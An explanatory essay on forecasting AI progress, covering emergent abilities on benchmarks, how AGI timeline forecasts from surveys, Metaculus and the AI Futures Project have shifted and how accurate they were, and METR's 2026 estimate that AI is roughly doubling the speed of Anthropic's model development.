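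| Training compute (operations) | Tasks solved, thresholds spread evenly | Tasks solved, 60 sharing a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 25 | 10 |
| 10²² | 50 | 20 |
| 10²³ | 75 | 90 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 100 |

If the thresholds are evenly spread, doubling the compute adds seven or eight tasks the model can do. A forecaster could predict that number without knowing which tasks they will be. This fits Owen's finding that forecasts of average scores were about three times as accurate as forecasts for individual tasks. Breadth jumps only if many tasks have thresholds close together, as in the right-hand column.

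BIG-bench provides a rough test. Wei and colleagues sorted its 210 tasks by hand. By a count of their lists, 67 were emergent, 58 improved smoothly, and on 45 no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, lists the model with which each of the 67 emergent tasks first appeared. Combining that list with the models' training compute gives:

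| Model | Training compute (operations) | New tasks | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 | 2 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 | 5 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 34 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8 | 42 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 | 67 |

After a slow start, the total rises at a fairly constant rate. It grows by about 32 tasks for each tenfold increase in compute from the smallest PaLM to LaMDA, and by about 38 from LaMDA to the largest PaLM. This looks much more like tasks crossing their thresholds at evenly spread levels of compute than like all of them crossing at once.

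The data are too thin to prove that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The table mixes three families of models, and the 15 tasks listed for the largest GPT-3 can't be explained by its slightly greater compute than the middle PaLM. The table also has a gap just below the largest PaLM, so the abilities behind its 25 new tasks could have appeared one by one or all at once. A proper test would need one family with many closely spaced sizes, and several training runs at each size.

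MMLU looks more like a case of many subjects sharing one threshold. Wei counts 51 of its 57 subjects as emergent, 7 with the small Chinchilla and 44 with the large one. All the subjects use the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't handle it will fail every subject, whatever it knows. Once the model learns the format, its existing knowledge of law, nutrition and astronomy may show up in its scores all at once. The number of subjects it passes would then jump by far more than its knowledge had grown.

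Du's four benchmarks also share a threshold, and they are harder to explain this way because the maths problems aren't multiple-choice. But the four cover only two kinds of task in two languages, and the other eight benchmarks had been improving all along.

A general technique could produce a larger jump because it can improve performance on many tasks at once. Wei and colleagues report two such techniques that seemed to need large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped LaMDA only at about 68 billion weights. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, but made a model with 68 billion weights better at them.

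Within months, people found ways for smaller models to benefit from instructions too. Other researchers got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion weights, and OpenAI fine-tuned one with 1.3 billion that human raters preferred to much larger models. The reasoning models of 2024, which also work through intermediate steps, came closer to improving performance on many tasks at once. But the Epoch Capabilities Index shows at most a small jump when they arrived, followed by faster progress.

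## How forecasters have read the period after 2022

Broad measures of AI progress rose fairly smoothly after 2022, but forecasts of when general AI would arrive changed less smoothly. Some moved decades earlier within about a year.

Most of the record comes from four sources. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues give the medians from its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports one result from the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026. On Metaculus, anyone can submit forecasts on two questions about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The AI Futures Project, a small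 group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, gives the group's newest forecast.

The table also includes Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders. The Metaculus dates before 2026 are approximate.

| Forecaster | Made | What has to happen | Median date, unless stated |
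|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| | 2022 | The same for every occupation | 2164 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Start of 2022 | One system passes four tests | Early 2040s |
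| | Summer 2022 | | Late 2020s |
| | Spring 2023 | | About 2026 |
| | July 2026 | | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Start of 2022 | One system passes harder tests, including a robot task | 2050s |
| | July 2026 | | October 2032 |
| Shane Legg | October 2023 | AI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | March 2025 | AI has all the cognitive abilities of people | In 5 to 10 years |
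| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (if it happens before 2100) |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027 |
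| | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 medians for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, in a text largely drafted by language models, explain the gap by saying that automating all labour also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases, so much of the gap probably comes from how people picture a task and a job.

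The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about AI itself, and the different wording of their milestones can't explain the gap between their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's last milestone requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating 90% of professionals, as the Institute's requires. Yet the AI Futures Project gives its harder milestone a substantial chance of being reached two decades before the Institute's median date for the easier one.

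### What counts as "weakly general" on Metaculus

For Metaculus's easier question, one system has to do four things:

- hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people;
- score at least 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, like the one about the trophy and the suitcase;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
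- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can explain an exam answer or describe its progress in the game. This rules out a router that passes each test to a different specialized system.

Within about two months in the spring of 2022, Google introduced PaLM and DeepMind introduced Chinchilla and Gato. The crowd's forecast date moved earlier by more than ten years. Gato was especially relevant because a single network handled both language and Atari games.

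Language models soon came close to two of the conditions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths, around the 89th percentile, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems. But the question remained open, and its forecast date moved later, from about 2026 to August 2028, while models improved quickly.

Some of that movement is automatic, because forecasters who expected an event in 2026 have to choose a later date if it hasn't happened by then. The crowd may also have overreacted in 2022 and 2023. But the conditions have become hard to test. The Loebner Prize hasn't run since 2019. A model that trains on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check. The Atari condition tests learning efficiency, but companies have little reason to run an old game for 100 hours under these rules. Forecasters therefore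 have to predict what models can do, whether anyone will run the tests, and whether Metaculus will accept the results.

The harder question has a different problem, which is that it combines office skills with robotics. It requires a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions. If robots turn out to be the slowest part, the forecast mostly reflects when people expect the robot to succeed, and an employer can learn little from it about when AI will be able to do office work.

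### How accurate the forecasts were

Nobody can score the dates for general AI yet, but many shorter forecasts have come due.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their median forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they predicted 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. They were too optimistic only about a test that uses images deliberately altered to fool the model.

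The MATH forecast turned out too low because of one model, Minerva, which Google published at the end of June 2022. Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The best published score before it was 6.9%, so a month earlier the same forecast would have looked too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked superforecasters and experts about long-term dangers and included some shorter questions about AI. In 2025 the Institute checked how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

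| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A probability of 2.3% is about 1 in 43, so a single miss like that could be bad luck. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although they aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. The table is good evidence that the experts understood this technology better than the superforecasters did, but it doesn't show that the experts would also be better at predicting its effects on politics or employment.

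Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared more recent forecasts with results in October 2026. He had joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, and some of the forecasts are his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
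| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. He found that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious. AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

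*AI 2027* also did well by his account, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It forecast a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Researchers in the December 2024 survey expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and Todd gave it only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved such a problem. Mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years.

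Todd chose which forecasts to include, and they cover only about 18 months. Most concern benchmarks or revenue, where AI has done best. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. AI researchers haven't always been too cautious, since those AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected slightly more milestones by 2022 than AI systems reached.

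Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-curve on which equal steps in capability add equal amounts to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a benchmark move from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year is therefore predicting a sharp slowdown.

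### A break, or a steady trend that people noticed late

Some people who changed their forecasts think language models were a break from earlier AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for finding security weaknesses in neural networks, describes a similar change of mind more fully. From about 2018 to 2021, he regarded language models as toys that might help with particular tasks, such as translation. GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM didn't change his mind. He had been fairly sure that predicting the next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Models then passed that limit and became very useful in his own work.

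Carlini wrote in March 2025 that language models might outperform experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He compared the second possibility to the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved and never recovered. Anyone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected a base on the moon. He asked people who believe in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, so that they would know if a model passed it. Carlini was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but said he had no inside information.

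The idea of a break fits his experience, and it explains why forecasts based on separate trends for chess, translation and image recognition stopped being very useful. But scaling laws still predicted loss, and forecasters could have extended a broad index of performance through most of the period. Those separate trends failed more badly than the trends in computing power and overall performance.

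Shane Legg's forecast supports the view that progress was steady and many people noticed late. He had been giving dates around 2028 since about 2009, based largely on the growth of computing power, so he had no reason to change them after the models of 2022. But a forecaster can also keep the same date for years out of stubbornness, and we can't call him right yet because 2028 hasn't arrived.

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, put the chance by 2030 at about 15%, and published her reasons. Progress had continued as networks grew, with no major failure of the kind that would have counted against her method. She also came to think that a model might be able to learn new tasks without special training on very long examples. GPT-3's in-context learning had made that more plausible, which favoured the short-horizon anchors in her model,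 which needed less training compute. She changed her estimate because several doubts about large networks had failed to come true, not because of any single benchmark score. In 2026 she again found that she had been too cautious about time horizons.

Steady progress alone can't explain everything after 2024, when the Epoch index began to rise faster. Todd now thinks he should have trusted the new rate sooner and given more weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

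### New ideas, or slow effects

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in February 2023 that language models were "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He argues that human-level AI needs a model of the physical world so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan ahead, and that text alone won't provide one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022.

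Progress since then has been much faster than that title suggests. Models' results in mathematics are a particular problem for the view that they can only imitate text they have seen. But many leading mathematics systems added search, reinforcement learning or automatic checking to next-token prediction. LeCun and Marcus could reasonably count some of these as the new ideas they asked for. If so, their view is compatible with short timelines, because companies found and adopted those ideas within a few years.

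Marcus has also criticised how forecasters use METR's time horizons. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay on his blog, praises METR's tasks but objects to measuring a task's difficulty for AI by how long a person needs to do it. It singles out a claim then circulating online that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. The sceptics were right to doubt this, as models in early 2026 still failed almost all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, although most of those took far longer than an hour.

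Ramez Naam makes a related objection with newer data. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, that gap would mean a delay of only a little over two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. At that rate, the gap would keep widening. *AI 2027* can therefore be nearly on schedule for revenue but far behind on task length.

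Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed the ladder of generality, think that even a very capable AI would change society slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which they also count as "normal" despite its enormous effects. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, creating useful products, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

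The economists Moll and Imas (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, although they accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is more reasonable. Even 4–5% would be a huge change for a rich country. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with about seven at 10%.

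The argument from slow adoption is much stronger for the economy than for AI research. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, but an AI company can use a new model internally the day it finishes training. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to stop AI from speeding up its own development.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR investigated whether this had started to happen, and its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

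METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Several ranges surround the estimate:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
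| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same method with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every doubtful choice in the analysis. The low end of the wider range, 1.1, would mean that progress has hardly sped up.

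METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these informal polls little weight because staff answered them quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

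A formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how different those two gains can be:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour became 12 times as productive and R&D compute (the computing power researchers use to test ideas) stayed the same, progress would be 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. That exceeds even the threefold speedup that METR wouldn't have found surprising. Researchers would need to be about 3.2 times as productive to make progress 1.9 times as fast through labour alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, had already said that a genuine fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines. By this formula, that gain would make progress about 2.1 times as fast.

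METR lists other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look higher by comparison. However, further automation could speed up progress more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

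Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's heavy redaction of METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

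METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

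### Replies to METR

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic sped up but question how much of the change is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that R&D compute matters as well as training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the speed of progress, but doubling labour alone increases it only 1.46 times. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

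In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI research tools had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

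METR's own figure of 1.4 times for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, and METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But late adoption doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's unreleased 2026 models raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7 times.

The total revenue of a group of companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post on Todd's blog from May 2026, puts the yearly growth of leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Over this period OpenAI grew 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. Suppose one company earns 100 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined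 revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who sees only the total could easily conclude that something new had happened.

The shape of Anthropic's own trend is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This amateur fit matched the data well, but with so few points, a good match is weak evidence. A one-off jump would be much less worrying than a slope that keeps increasing.

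### How the AI Futures Project used the estimate

Most of the forecasters who changed their forecasts in November 2026 did so because of METR's report. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says many people shortened their timelines after reading METR's report. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

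Lifland and colleagues converted METR's conclusions into a single number. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They then estimated by several methods when a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team:

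| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

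The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, and an error in either would shift those dates together. The last method is the most doubtful. The group's model had treated the 1.7 figure as very unlikely, so the few runs that match it also use unusually fast assumptions. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a figure of 1.2 for May 2026, the dates moved later. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and they say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

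Tadepalli's objection would also make a large difference. If AI accounts for 45% of the extra speed instead of 80%, the figure falls from about 1.7 to about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, but they also assume that companies won't deliberately slow down by much.

The competing explanations for Anthropic's acceleration imply different outcomes for 2027. If Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI's earlier gains, its models should keep improving at about the new rate, with no further acceleration. If AI research tools are the main cause, progress should speed up again as those tools improve, and OpenAI should see the same effect, unless experiments or data become a bottleneck. Both companies may use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders would see the difference late.
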